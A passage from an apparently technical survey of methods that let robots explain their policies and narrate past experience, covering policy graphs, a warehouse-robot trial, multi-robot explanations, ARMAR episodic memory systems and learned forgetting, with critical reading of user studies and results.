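Some students who tried Hayes and Shah's method found its answers too wordy and gave up on them. Shortening an answer helps only if the program drops the right conditions, so researchers who extended the method had to decide which conditions to drop. Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki (2019) explicitly aimed for focused and robust explanations in *Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies*. Other researchers changed how a program groups states, tried the method on a warehouse robot, or adapted it to teams of robots. The work on teams included the largest user tests.

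### Grouping states by their value

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) criticise an earlier natural-language method because an operator has to specify its "important program state variables" and "important functions". Their description fits Hayes and Shah's program. They also object to methods that need a model of the environment, since the model may be more complicated than the policy being explained.

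Their alternative is an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states in which the robot takes the same action and has a similar expected future reward. Each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another. A reader can follow the edges to see what the robot will probably do over several steps. Hayes and Shah's answers don't show this.

The program first sorts the recorded states by the action that the policy takes in them. Within each group, it then calculates how much each yes-or-no feature matters:

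I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states in which the feature is false and true, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. A state's value is the total reward the robot can expect from it. Suppose the inspection robot waits in 100 recorded states. The feed is off in half of them, with an average value of −10, and on in the other half, with an average value of −2. The importance of the feed is then (−10 + 2) × 0.5 = −4. The program ignores the sign, so if the threshold is 1, it splits the group into "feed on" and "feed off". If the colour of the part changes the average value by only 0.2, its importance is 0.1 and the program leaves colour out. The program keeps splitting until no feature's importance exceeds the threshold in any group.

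This program defines each group exactly, by an action and a few feature values, without anyone deciding which features matter. Like Hayes and Shah's program, it can present a coincidence as a reason. It can also merge situations that a person would keep apart. If the robot waits for a late part in some states and for a technician in others, and both delays carry the same penalty, the values provide no basis for separating them.

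Topin and Veloso tested the graphs in a simulated factory where making one item uses up others. With 15 items, the factory has 32,768 possible states. The program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93 percent of the time after seeing 10 percent of the states that did not end the task, and 98.7 percent of the time after seeing 80 percent of them. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of groups growing more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion.

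Nobody tested whether people could read the graphs. The simulation also didn't require the hardest part of Hayes and Shah's method, because its features were already yes-or-no facts people would understand, such as whether the robot has a certain item.

### A trial on a warehouse robot

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) applied Hayes and Shah's method to a simulated warehouse robot at the telecommunications company Ericsson. A neural network adjusted the robot's speed whenever an obstacle was near. The network took 17 numbers as input, including the distance to the closest obstacle in each of 12 directions.

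Iucci's six predicates reduced this to the nearest obstacle's distance and the robot's speed, each with three possible values. The obstacle was in the critical zone (within about 30 centimetres), the warning zone (up to about 62 centimetres) or the safe zone, and the robot was slow, medium or fast, which made nine possible states. Iucci also grouped the network's 12 speed settings into four actions: stop, slow down, keep the same speed and speed up.

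The program could then state the entire policy in four short sentences, beginning "I will stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone." Iucci also published how often the robot had chosen each action in each state, over 52,233 decisions. These counts show how often each sentence was true:

| Situation | Action in the summary | How often the robot chose it | Next most frequent action |
|---|---|---|---|
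| Obstacle in critical zone | Stop | 46% | Slow down (23%) |
| Obstacle in warning zone | Slow down | 31% | Keep the same speed (28%) |
| Obstacle in safe zone, robot slow | Keep the same speed | 33% | Speed up (31%) |
| Obstacle in safe zone, robot medium or fast | Speed up | 35% | Keep the same speed (30%) |

The summary matched 35 percent of the robot's decisions overall. With an obstacle in the critical zone, the robot chose to speed up 15 percent of the time, which a person working next to it would want to know. Hayes and Shah's measures of overstatement and understatement would not reveal this problem. Both would be zero, because the sentences perfectly describe the states in which each action was the most frequent.

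Some of the variation probably arose because Iucci recorded the robot while it was still learning, so the records mix earlier and later behaviour. Topin and Veloso's program guards against this by discarding any recorded action that the current policy would not take.

The near-ties also undermine the answers to "why not" questions. In one of Iucci's examples, the robot sped up while moving at medium speed with the nearest obstacle in the safe zone. Asked why the robot did not slow down, the program answered that the obstacle was in the safe zone. But the robot slowed down in 31 percent of its decisions in that state and sped up in 32 percent, so the stated reason explains almost nothing about why it chose one over the other. Iucci notes that this kind of answer fails altogether when the robot departs from its usual action. By the published counts, the robot did so in about 65 percent of its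 decisions.

Iucci had also left out the direction of the obstacle to keep the number of states manageable. A robot turning towards a person and one turning away could therefore get the same description.

Even so, the answers helped with debugging. After only 1,000 rounds of training, the program's answer about fast driving was that the robot would speed up with an obstacle in the critical zone and slow down otherwise. A developer would immediately recognize this as dangerous. The summary of the longer-trained policy pointed to a smaller fault, since a slow robot with nothing nearby should speed up. Iucci suggested changing the reward to correct this. A rough description of what the robot tends to do is enough to find such faults, but someone deciding whether to step in front of it also needs to know the exceptions. In the thesis, Iucci recommends the method for non-experts as well as developers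 but reports no test with either group.

### Leaving out irrelevant conditions

An answer about several robots has to cover what they do together. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapted Hayes and Shah's three kinds of question to teams that had learned by trial and error. In its main example, a flying robot and two ground robots must rescue a victim, put out a fire and remove an obstacle. The rescue requires the flying robot and one ground robot.

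The simplest adaptation applies every predicate to every robot. Asked when the flying robot rescues the victim, this version answered that it does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue, and the answer omits that the flying robot needs a partner.

Boggess and colleagues added a relevance filter, which uses facts about the tasks that a person has supplied. For this question, it works in three steps:

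1. It selects the robots that could take part, which here are all three.
2. It selects the predicates about the victim and discards those about the fire and the obstacle.
3. It lists the combinations of actions that would achieve the rescue: the flying robot with the first ground robot, or the flying robot with the second. Only states in which the team performs one of these combinations count as examples of a rescue.

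The program then simplifies the conditions as before. In one filtered answer from the user study, robot III rescues the victim when it detects the victim and so does robot I or robot II. The filter also saves computing time. Six predicates for each of three robots make 18 yes-or-no facts, and keeping only the two predicates about the victim reduces these to six. By the researchers' formula, this cuts the worst-case amount of computation from about 134 million to about 400.

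In the user test, 116 people each answered six multiple-choice questions using filtered answers and six using unfiltered ones. A typical question showed a map and asked whether, according to the explanation, a particular robot would rescue the victim there. On average, people got 5.2 out of 6 right with the filter and 2.3 without it. They also rated the filtered answers significantly higher on all seven scales, which included understanding, satisfaction and trust. Judging from the published statistics, the researchers treated all 1,392 responses as independent, although each person gave 12 of them. This overstates the certainty of the results, but the gap in scores is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

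The gap is harder to interpret because the filtered answers had fewer distractions but also included facts about cooperation that the other answers lacked and some questions depended on. Much of the improvement may have come from adding the right condition rather than removing the wrong ones. The designer had also given the filter that condition in advance.

The same paper describes a way to summarise a policy that doesn't require a question. The program finds the most probable sequence of states from the start of the mission to its end, then draws a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each completed task or set of tasks. Even the most probable sequence can be unlikely to happen. For a team of four robots, it had 23 states, and if each of the 22 steps had a probability of 90 percent, the whole sequence would happen only about 10 percent of the time.

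The 116 participants also compared these charts with animations of the same sequence. On average, they answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations, but they rated the charts significantly higher only for completeness. The animations had slightly higher average ratings for understanding, reliability and trust.

### Questions about the order of tasks

An answer about when a robot removes an obstacle can't settle whether a whole plan would work. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) let people propose an order of tasks and ask why the team does not follow it. The program turns the proposal into a formula:

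P>0 [ ◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ …)) ]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and τ₁ is the first task along with the robots assigned to it. The formula is true if the team has some chance of completing the first task and later the second. A model checker, which searches every path through a graph, looks for such a sequence in the recorded behaviour.

If the program finds no match, the proposed plan may be missing from the recordings, so the program runs the policy again, starting with the states that got furthest through the plan. If there is still no match, it explains the first task that fails, corrects the plan and repeats the check.

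Suppose someone proposes that robots I and II remove the obstacle, then robot I rescues the victim, then robots II and III fight the fire. The program first reports that the team has to fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and moves that step to the start. The corrected plan fails at the rescue, so the program reports that robot I needs help from robot III. With robot III added to the rescue, the plan works and the program stops.

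A plan the program accepts may be impossible, although the researchers argue that it must be possible because every step of it occurred in a recording. The graph records only which robots have completed which tasks, so it merges situations that differ in other ways, such as where the robots are. A plan could therefore join the steps one run took to reach a merged state with the steps another run took to leave it, even if no single run could do both.

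In the user study, 88 people saw a plan that worked, a plan that failed, and an explanation of why it failed. They then judged whether a third plan would work. The baseline, a single-robot method adapted to teams, explained only the first failure in a plan. In the published example, the third plan follows the right order but leaves robot I to rescue the victim alone, so people needed the explanation of the second failure to reject it.

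Participants judged 3.1 out of 4 plans correctly with the full explanations and 0.6 with the baseline. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give two correct answers on average, so the baseline explanations must have led people to the wrong answer or to the third option, "not sure". Participants rated the full explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering the questions, but not for completeness, the quality in which the two versions differed most. Boggess and colleagues suggest that completeness was an exception because people did not know how many failures there were to explain.

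### Robots without a shared controller

In those two papers, a single policy controlled the whole team and had information about every robot. In the work on decentralised teams, each robot had its own policy and observed only its surroundings. The robots shared no clock, so their records did not always show which of two tasks came first.

Boggess and colleagues combine the records by using tasks that robots complete together. Suppose the records are as follows:

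| Robot | First task | Next task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D |
| 2 | A | C |
| 4 | C | D |

Robots 2 and 4 completed task C together, so A came before C and C before D. Task B also came before D, but its order relative to C is unknown. The program draws these relations as a Hasse diagram, a graph with an arrow between two tasks only when their order is known.

If a user asks when robots 2 and 4 complete task C, the program answers that A must be complete and that B "may" need to be. This is more careful than leaving B out or listing it as a requirement. However, "may" covers both a task that could be a condition for C and an unrelated task that happened at an unknown time, and a listener cannot tell which is meant.

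The study of these answers had 21 participants. The baseline applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the results, so it listed only certain conditions. Each participant answered two questions of each kind ("when", "why not" and "what") with the baseline's answers and two with the new ones. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the new answers for all three kinds. The average improvement was very large, between 2.2 and 3.0 times the standard deviation of the improvements across participants. They also rated the new answers significantly higher on all seven scales and took no longer to respond.

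At least one kind of question gave the new version an advantage. In the published example, people had to select every task that *could* come next, and only the new answers listed the uncertain tasks.

A separate study with 20 people compared new summaries of whole missions with a baseline that showed a graph for each robot. The new summaries gave the three most frequent plans, each with a table of assignments and rules about order. Participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They were told their scores before rating the summaries, but rated the new ones significantly higher only for completeness.

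### Answer length, relevance and team size

None of these team studies varied answer length alone, so they can't show how long an answer should be. They suggest that a longer answer can work better if the extra words are relevant to the question. For one "why not" question about three robots, the relevance filter lengthened the answer from one clause to two by adding the need for cooperation. For decentralised teams, answers about what happens next often listed more tasks than the baseline did, and participants who used these longer answers made fewer mistakes without slowing down.

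Like Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, the five comparisons show why a designer should not rely on ratings to choose between explanations:

| What the researchers tested | People | Correct answers, new version against baseline | Scales with significantly higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a relevance filter | 116 | 5.2 against 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Charts of a mission | 116 | 1.8 against 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
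| Answers about task order | 88 | 3.1 against 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| Summaries of decentralised missions | 20 | 4.25 against 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Answers about decentralised teams | 21 | Higher for all three kinds of question | 7 of 7 |

People answered more questions correctly in every comparison, but in two of the five they hardly preferred the version that had helped them.

In all five comparisons, the researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, used simulated robots and wrote the questions themselves. Participants therefore never had to work out what to ask, and the researchers could make sure that the relevant predicates existed. These conditions are quite different from those facing an operator dealing with an unexpected fault.

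The evidence on larger teams is mostly about computing time. The program took 3.9 seconds to answer a "when" question about a warehouse team of 19 robots with the filter, producing seven clauses, but could not answer it within an hour without the filter. For four robots collecting food in a simulated game, the filter shortened the answer from ten clauses to two. The published sample questions from the user studies involve only three or four robots, so it is unclear whether people could follow an answer about 19.

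The number of tasks can be a bigger obstacle than the number of robots. For a decentralised warehouse team of only four robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. The program generated this answer in less than a second, but it was too long to use. Hayes and Shah's limit on the number of clauses would have blocked it. For their mission summaries, Boggess and colleagues propose letting the user first choose a few robots or tasks, such as the robots nearby.

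## Narrating from stored experience on the ARMAR robots (2017–2026)

A policy explanation covers many runs, so it cannot establish whether the robot put the cereal away on Tuesday. Answering that question requires an episodic memory, a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, what it did and what its goals were. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany have built several programs that narrate from such memories for their ARMAR humanoid robots. The first, in 2017, used templates, and later ones used neural networks and general-purpose language models. Over the same period, the recordings grew from single kitchen tasks to weeks of operation, and the amount a robot could report came to depend on how much of its experience it had stored.

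### A kitchen log in three layers

CoBot's program narrated routes from a plan and a map. Zhu, Perera and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, adapted the method to ARMAR-III, which has two arms, five-fingered hands and a wheeled base. Their program narrates from a log that the robot writes as it works. The log and the narration use three layers:

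| Layer | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A whole activity, such as preparing a salad | Inferred from the sequence of motions |
| Action | One step of a plan, such as grasping a cup | The robot's planner |
| Primitive action | One segment of the base's route or a hand's path, or a grasp or release | Sensor data |

The logging program adds an entry whenever something changes. It starts a new entry for the base when the path planner sets a new intermediate target, and for a hand at each sampled point along its path. It infers a grasp when the finger joints bend by more than a threshold while the hand is closing. The published rule does not check that the hand is holding anything, so closing an empty hand could still produce the sentence "I grasped vitaliscereal."

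The program uses three maps to turn positions into words. One lists fixed facilities such as the sink and the fridge, another lists marks that a person has placed on these facilities, such as the centre and corners of a table, and the third tracks objects that the robot can move. The program usually labels a position with the nearest entry. In one example, the base starts 10 centimetres from the map's point for the sideboard and over two metres from the next nearest facility listed, so the label is unlikely to be wrong.

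To describe the direction of a hand movement, the program compares angles instead of distances:

θ = arccos( r · o / (|r| |o|) )

Here r is the hand's movement and o is the line from its starting point to a mark. The program names the mark with the smallest angle between r and o. If the hand moves straight to the right, a mark 20 centimetres to the right and 20 forward is at an angle of 45 degrees, and a mark 50 to the right and 10 forward is at 11 degrees. The program reports a movement towards the second mark, although the first is closer.

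Zhu and colleagues kept two of CoBot's three parameters, abstraction and specificity, and replaced locality with one called "semantic", which selects the layer. Abstraction determines whether the robot gives coordinates, nearby landmarks or a rough direction such as "leftwards", while specificity adds details such as speed, distance and which hand moved. These two settings work only in the lowest layer, so a listener who asks for the steps of the plan gets them in one fixed form. Users can also specify a time and an object in their query, which replaces locality and suits a kitchen better because everything there happens within a few metres.

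### One box of cereal at two settings

In the main example, ARMAR-III carries a box of cereal from a sideboard to a control table. The user asks for the lowest layer, with landmarks and the second level of specificity, and the program describes every log entry.

In an early sentence of the result, the right hand moves "from tableCenter to tableCorner1", a distance given as 44.345375 millimetres. On the published map, those two marks are 80 centimetres apart. The hand had moved only 4.4 centimetres, but that was enough to change the nearest mark from the centre to the corner. Each label follows the rule correctly, but together they wrongly imply that the hand travelled from the centre to the corner.

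The sentence about the base has a different fault, a turn of 223.412857 degrees in one second. This is the difference between the two recorded headings, but the same change of heading takes only 137 degrees in the other direction. The program apparently subtracted one angle from the other without checking which direction was shorter. The six decimal places in the speeds are also meaningless, because all the durations in the example are whole seconds.

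At the action layer, the program writes one sentence for each step of the plan, followed by the step's duration. Zhu and colleagues show this setting for a task in which the robot moves a green cup. For the cereal, the same templates would produce something like "I picked up vitaliscereal on the sideboard with my right hand. I moved from sideboard to controltable. I put down vitaliscereal." This version is much easier to follow and avoids the errors above, because its words come from the planner rather than from measurements.

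However, the log entry for an action does not record whether the action succeeded. It contains only a name, parameters and two timestamps, so the account could be the same even if the robot dropped the box.

The evaluation could not have revealed this, because Zhu and colleagues tested the program in a simulator where inaccurate motion or perception never causes a movement to fail. They report that the narrations matched the requested settings and were correct for other objects the robot could grasp, but they give no scores and did not test the narrations on people. They said they built the system because users would wonder what had happened when a task went wrong or took too long.

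The user set the level of detail in this system by supplying parameter values. Inferring those values from ordinary conversation, which the CoBot team had already attempted, was left for later.

### Networks trained on generated questions

The kitchen program could describe an episode, but answering a question such as "Did you see the red cup?" required another template and a rule for finding the answer. In *Deep Episodic Memory for Verbalization of Robot Experience*, Bärmann, Peller-Konrad and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to describe episodes and answer questions about them.

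Their network reads a snapshot of the robot's state every five seconds, or sooner if the current action changes. A snapshot includes camera images, joint positions, detected objects and the planner's record of the action and its outcome. One part of the network compresses each snapshot into a list of numbers, and these lists are the episodic memory. A small pretrained language model, T5, then combines the memory with a question to produce an answer. The network compresses each snapshot before it receives a question, so it must learn which details to keep without using the question as a guide.

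To generate enough training examples, the researchers recorded 1,011 episodes in simulation, using three objects and five locations, and wrote a grammar that turned the planner's records into questions and answers. The questions ranged from "What did you do?" to "How long exactly did it take to release the red cup at 03 PM?" The grammar set how much detail the answer to each kind of question included, and the network learned this along with the facts.

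The researchers joined episodes into longer histories and counted fully correct answers to new questions from the same grammar. They also trained a version that received only the question, to measure how well a network could do by guessing.

| Episodes in the history | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with images | 54% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| Network without images | 57% | 38% | 33% | 27% | 23% |
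| Question only | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With ten episodes, the complete network was only three percentage points better than guessing. The researchers had trained it on histories of at most five episodes, but its accuracy had already halved at that length. They point out that about three quarters of its answers were at least partly correct, but this was also true of the version that saw no episodes. That version gave the same answer 59 percent of the time, which was that it had tried and failed to move a juice and a red cup to the countertop. This answer was often partly correct because it contains so many common facts.

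The network did much worse on questions in people's own words. Of 50 such questions about simulated episodes, it answered seven correctly and gave irrelevant answers to 23. On recordings from the real ARMAR-III, it correctly answered 39 percent of the grammar's questions about single episodes but only three of 13 questions written by people. The main obstacle was therefore the wording of the questions. T5 had learned general English before this training but lost most of that ability during it.

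A rule-based program would have done better on the test itself. The grammar derived the correct answers from the planner's records, which the network also received, so the script that produced the test could answer every question in it. Bärmann and colleagues acknowledge that rules and a database could solve the same problem. They chose a network because they hoped it would eventually handle freer language and combine many kinds of unlabeled sensor data.

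Work at Columbia University came closer to the second aim. In *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, DeChant and Bauer (2022) generated summaries from video frames or from a planner's text. In *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023) trained one model to produce summaries and answer nine types of generated questions from video frames alone. The simulated robot did household chores such as slicing an apple and chilling it in the fridge.

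The user could ask for a one-sentence summary ("summarize what you did"), such as "throw out a chilled piece of apple", or for an account of every main step ("narrate what you did"). People had written the example summaries. A program had produced the example narrations by converting the planner's steps into plain English, so for narrations the network was learning to reproduce template-like text without seeing the plan.

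| Output | Completely correct, familiar rooms | Completely correct, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a certain object? | 95% | 91% |
| What did you do just after an action? (action described in a person's words) | 91% | 73% |
| Full narration | 85% | 48% |

The score for full narrations is strict because a single word that differs from the reference text counts as a failure, even if the difference is harmless. For example, the model might write "go to the counter" when the reference text had "go to the apple" and the apple was on the counter. However, in new rooms about 5 percent of the words in the model's narrations did not appear in the reference text, often because it had misidentified a small object.

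The model tended to repeat these errors across its outputs. In one episode, it mistook a book for a pen in its short summary, its narration and its answer to a question. A suspicious user who asked a follow-up question would have got the same wrong information.

DeChant and colleagues also tested the model without useful video by showing it the same images for every episode. It then produced almost no correct narrations, so the model given real video had clearly learned from what the robot saw. But even without useful video, it correctly answered more than 80 percent of questions about whether one action came before another, because household tasks follow predictable sequences. A robot that relies on the usual order of events will be wrong when something unusual happens. The researchers removed these ordering questions from the test.

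The model still struggled with unfamiliar content. When the researchers left five objects out of training entirely, it could not narrate any episode involving them. When it was trained to answer questions about these objects but not to narrate episodes involving them, it got 52 percent of the narrations right in familiar rooms. A small test used questions that falsely suggested the model had seen or done something. In familiar rooms, it correctly answered "no" to 83 percent of ordinary questions and 64 percent of those unlike its training data.

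### A tree of summaries

General-purpose language models removed the need to generate training questions, and they understood people's wording. They brought a new difficulty, because a robot's full record is too long to send to a model with every question. Researchers from both groups worked on this together. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, organise the record as a tree, with raw data at the bottom and increasingly broad summaries above it. A follow-up by Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, uses the same levels:

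| Level | Contents | How the program produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Images, joint positions, speech and other raw data | Recording |
| 1 | The objects and other facts known at one moment | The robot's stored scene information or vision models |
| 2 | An event | Rules start a new event when the scene or action changes or someone speaks |
| 3 | A goal, such as bringing an object to a person | Rules group events by the goal or skill in progress |
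| 4 and above | Summaries of longer periods | A language model groups the items below and describes each group |

On the robot, rules therefore still determine the lower levels, where a wrong fact would affect everything above it. The language model groups events where the grouping depends on their meaning. In an example from the 2026 version, a simulated agent opens a microwave, puts in a potato, closes the door, turns the microwave on and later turns it off. The model summarizes these five events as "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave". Zhu and colleagues' program could not produce the word "cooked" unless somebody defined it as an action. The model can do so from general knowledge, though in this case the agent's record also listed the potato as cooked.

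A question starts a search from the top of the tree:

1. The language model receives the question and the highest summaries, with everything below them hidden.
2. It opens a branch that looks relevant, which reveals the next level of summaries.
3. It continues opening branches until it finds the answer or gives up.
4. It writes the answer in its own words.

One summary may be enough to answer what the robot did on Monday, but to answer which arm it used to unload the dishwasher, the model has to search down to a single event. The question therefore suggests the level of detail, but the model determines how far to look and how much to report. Listeners can't fix the level in advance, as they could with CoBot's settings.

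The search is also limited because the model chooses which branches to open using summaries it wrote before the question was asked. If the summary for an afternoon mentions cooking but not the visitor who came in, a search for the visitor may never reach that branch. In both the 2024 and the 2026 work, failing to find information that was in the tree was a major source of errors.

Bärmann and colleagues tested the tree on simulated household recordings, videos from cameras worn by people, and recordings from the newer ARMAR-7 robot. The 2026 paper compares the same tree with a plain list of the level 3 goals, whose entries the model could also search and open. It measures how many tokens, or fragments of words, the language model processes.

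With histories of five simulated episodes, the tree answered 51 percent of questions correctly and used 14,600 tokens per question, including those needed to build it. The list answered 56 percent correctly and used 9,800 tokens. With 25 episodes, the tree used over 40 percent fewer tokens than the list (21,000 versus 37,000) but gave less than half as many correct answers (32 percent versus 71 percent).

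These questions are a hard test for a tree because they asked about details from long before the question, which summaries are likely to omit. But the list became impractical in the 2024 experiments with even longer histories, where its token use rose sharply and its accuracy fell once the text exceeded what the model could use effectively. The tree is therefore a good choice only for records that are too long for a list.

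### Templates again, with a language model to match the question

In 2025, Plewnia and Asfour of the Karlsruhe group went back to templates. Their system in *Combining Episodic Memory and LLMs for the Verbalization of Robot Experiences* uses a language model to recognise what the user is asking, and ordinary code to find and word the answer.

The code works directly on the robot's existing memory, so nobody has to convert it into text or summarise it before a question arrives. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture and its Implementation* (Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues, 2022) describes this memory, which was designed for all kinds of robot software and has an episodic part that records what happened, where and when.

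Suppose a user asks which objects the robot saw in the dishwasher when it last opened it. A small language model matches the question to a stored template and fills in two slots, "in the dishwasher" and "open the dishwasher". The template's code then searches backwards through the action records for that action, gets the time it occurred, and looks up what the robot saw at about that time. An answer template turns the list of objects into a sentence. If no stored template fits the question, a larger model, GPT-4.1, writes a new one and its code.

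Plewnia and Asfour tested 17 types of question on 87 tasks recorded from ARMAR-7 on five days over two months. The system answered 53 percent of the questions correctly with definitions that GPT-4.1 wrote, and 89 percent after one of the researchers corrected those definitions or wrote new ones where the model failed.

| Type of question | Model's definitions | With an expert's help |
|---|---|---|
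| Where were you at a certain time? | 100% | 100% |
| How many objects of a certain type are at a location? | 10% | 100% |
| When did you last do a certain action? | 20% | 50% |
| What did you do before or after a certain action? | 0% | 60% |

The method reached 89 percent with help from someone who knew the memory system well. A family with a household robot would get results closer to those in the first column. Some corrections were small, such as replacing an everyday name with the robot's internal one, but a user would need to know that the internal name existed.

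The researchers also tried the history tree on 12 of the question types. On average, it gave five fully correct answers and two partly correct ones. The template system was right for four types with the model's first definition and for five more after small corrections. The template system was better at counting and at recalling details incidental to the task, such as speech the robot had overheard. The tree did well on questions about the main object or purpose of an action, which its summaries usually mention.

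The template system used 418 tokens per question, compared with about 48,200 for the tree. Writing a new question definition took about 25,000 tokens, so a definition that works takes fewer tokens than answering a single question with the tree. The template system answered in 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 14.8 for the tree, which once took 81.

Despite this return to rules, users did not regain control over the level of detail. Whoever writes an answer template decides what it contains, and every user gets the same version. Plewnia and Asfour list this as a limitation compared with CoBot and the 2017 kitchen program.

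In a later extension, the level of detail depends on the available data. Plewnia and Asfour (2026), in *Who Was Where*, added face recognition so that ARMAR-7 could answer questions such as "Where did you last see Joana?" If the robot has linked the person to a nearby object, it answers that Joana was in the kitchen, close to the fridge. Otherwise, it names only the room. In 40 test questions about eight people, 19 answers gave both the correct room and the correct object, 18 were correct but gave only the room, one named the wrong object, and two gave the wrong location. A broader answer is sensible when data is missing, but the robot doesn't say that it lacks the exact position, so a listener might think it was just being brief.

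### Learning what to forget

None of these systems could stop the record from growing. *Learning to Forget* gives the history tree a way to do this and lets users influence what the robot keeps. The new version also builds the tree while the robot works instead of after someone asks a question.

Every item in the tree has an expiry time:

τ = t_end + Δt × γ

Here t_end is the time when the event ended and Δt is the default lifetime for that level, for example 15 minutes for raw data and one day for a goal. The factor γ is 1 for the lower levels and doubles with each level above the third, so broad summaries last longer than details. When an item expires, a language model rates its relevance with a number α, and the program extends its lifetime by α × Δt. For example, raw data from 10:00 expires at 10:15. If the program checks it at 10:40, it deletes the data if the rating is 1, which extends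 the lifetime only to 10:30, but keeps it for now if the rating is 2, which extends the lifetime to 10:45.

The language model bases its ratings on a list of rules in plain English, which it revises when a user complains that the robot has forgotten something. Under one rule, it keeps the exact time whenever the robot sees a valuable item, such as keys, and for a wallet it also keeps what the robot was doing. The same rules guide the summaries. In effect, the user chooses how detailed future accounts of each subject will be, but has to do so before the event. CoBot's listeners could ask for more detail after hearing a short account because the route was still available, whereas this system may no longer have a detail that no rule protected.

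In the parcel example, raw data about the cart in the corridor would expire after 15 minutes by default. If the recipient asked about the delay a week later, the answer would depend on whether a surviving summary mentioned the cart. But the program leaves a placeholder for each deleted period, so the answering model can at least detect the gap.

To test the learning, Bärmann and colleagues asked questions in two rounds. Each question in the first round concerned an event whose details had already expired. The robot then received feedback that it should always remember that kind of event, and a second question followed after the event had happened again. These are the results for five simulated episodes:

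| Version | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 2 | Items in the final tree (level 3 and above) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 tree, no forgetting | 58% | 44% | 95 | 14,600 |
| New tree, no forgetting | 48% | 28% | 132 | 9,100 |
| New tree, forgetting by age only | 18% | 16% | 43 | 8,300 |
| New tree, learned forgetting | 20% | 34% | 52 | 9,400 |

The paper's abstract reports that the system maintains accuracy while reducing memory by 45 percent and computation at question time by 35 percent, and that accuracy rises by 70 percent in the second round. That rise is from 20 to 34 percent. The two reductions match a comparison with the 2024 tree, which was still more accurate in the second round and answered 51 percent of questions correctly overall, against 27 percent for the new system. The claim that accuracy is maintained fits only a comparison with the new tree without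 forgetting, and only in the second round. Compared with that version, the system reduces memory by more but uses no fewer tokens per question.

Learning clearly helped compared with deleting items by age. But the feedback contained exactly what the next question would be about, and real users will not always be able to provide that. Even with this feedback, the low-level details were already gone for 64 percent of the second-round questions. With 25 episodes, the system's accuracy rose from 14 to 20 percent, slightly below the 22 percent that a version without learning reached in the second round.

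The researchers repeated the test with recordings from ARMAR-7, using 50 pairs of more natural questions. Fully correct answers rose from 12 to 20 percent, and answers that were at least partly correct doubled from 24 to 48 percent. The 2024 tree reached 44 and 52 percent in the second round. It had the advantage of building its summaries from the complete record, which isn't available to a robot that has to delete data as it goes.

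Forgetting also used about 153,000 tokens in the tests with five episodes and 3.4 million in those with ARMAR-7. The researchers acknowledge that the system needs more computation in total, but most of this can happen at night, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

Other recent systems use a simpler measure of what matters. HdM Stuttgart's *Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a memory for Kim, a humanoid robot head that holds conversations. The system selects past exchanges to recall by combining their similarity to the current topic with a score for the strength of each memory. Users don't have to state any rules, but they also have no list of rules to inspect or correct.

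ARMAR-7 ran the learned-forgetting system for several weeks. New events took 47 seconds on average to reach the tree, and 7.2 minutes at worst. In one conversation, the robot could not name anyone it had met, and the user told it that this information would have been important. Later, it answered that it had met Leonard in the kitchen on the afternoon of December 23.

In another conversation, a user asked whether the robot had successfully reached the fridge, and it said it had not. When the user asked why not, it said it had never tried. When the user asked both questions together, it said it had stopped before arriving because the navigation was aborted, and that the available history contained no reason for this. The second answer was fluent and gave a specific reason, but it contradicted the robot's own record. The system searches the memory afresh for each question, so it can draw on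 different parts of the record each time, and it does not check a new answer against the last one.

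## Language models that reword structured accounts of robot behaviour

On ARMAR-7, the language model that searched the history tree had to find the facts as well as word them. In other researchers' systems, an earlier step prepares an account of what the robot did or how its controller chooses actions, and the model only turns that account into readable English. A person can then inspect the facts separately from the wording. The final text may still be unfaithful, because the model can add to the account, leave parts out or misread it.

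### RONAR's three summaries

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes RONAR, a system that narrates a one-armed mobile robot called Stretch as it does housework, such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. A run sampled at regular intervals contains 1,018 moments on average, far too many to narrate, so RONAR keeps only "key events". These are moments when the robot moves to a new step of its plan or when enough movement has built up in the camera image and the joints.

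At the researchers' chosen threshold, this leaves about 30 moments per run. Only 62 percent of the failures in their recordings happened within 1.5 seconds of one of these moments. A later one may still show the consequences, such as an empty gripper, but the model has to infer the cause without data from the time of the failure.

For each key event, RONAR prepares three summaries:

| Summary | Contents | Example |
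|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Objects within a set distance, and how they are arranged | A stool is 0.93 metres in front of the robot |
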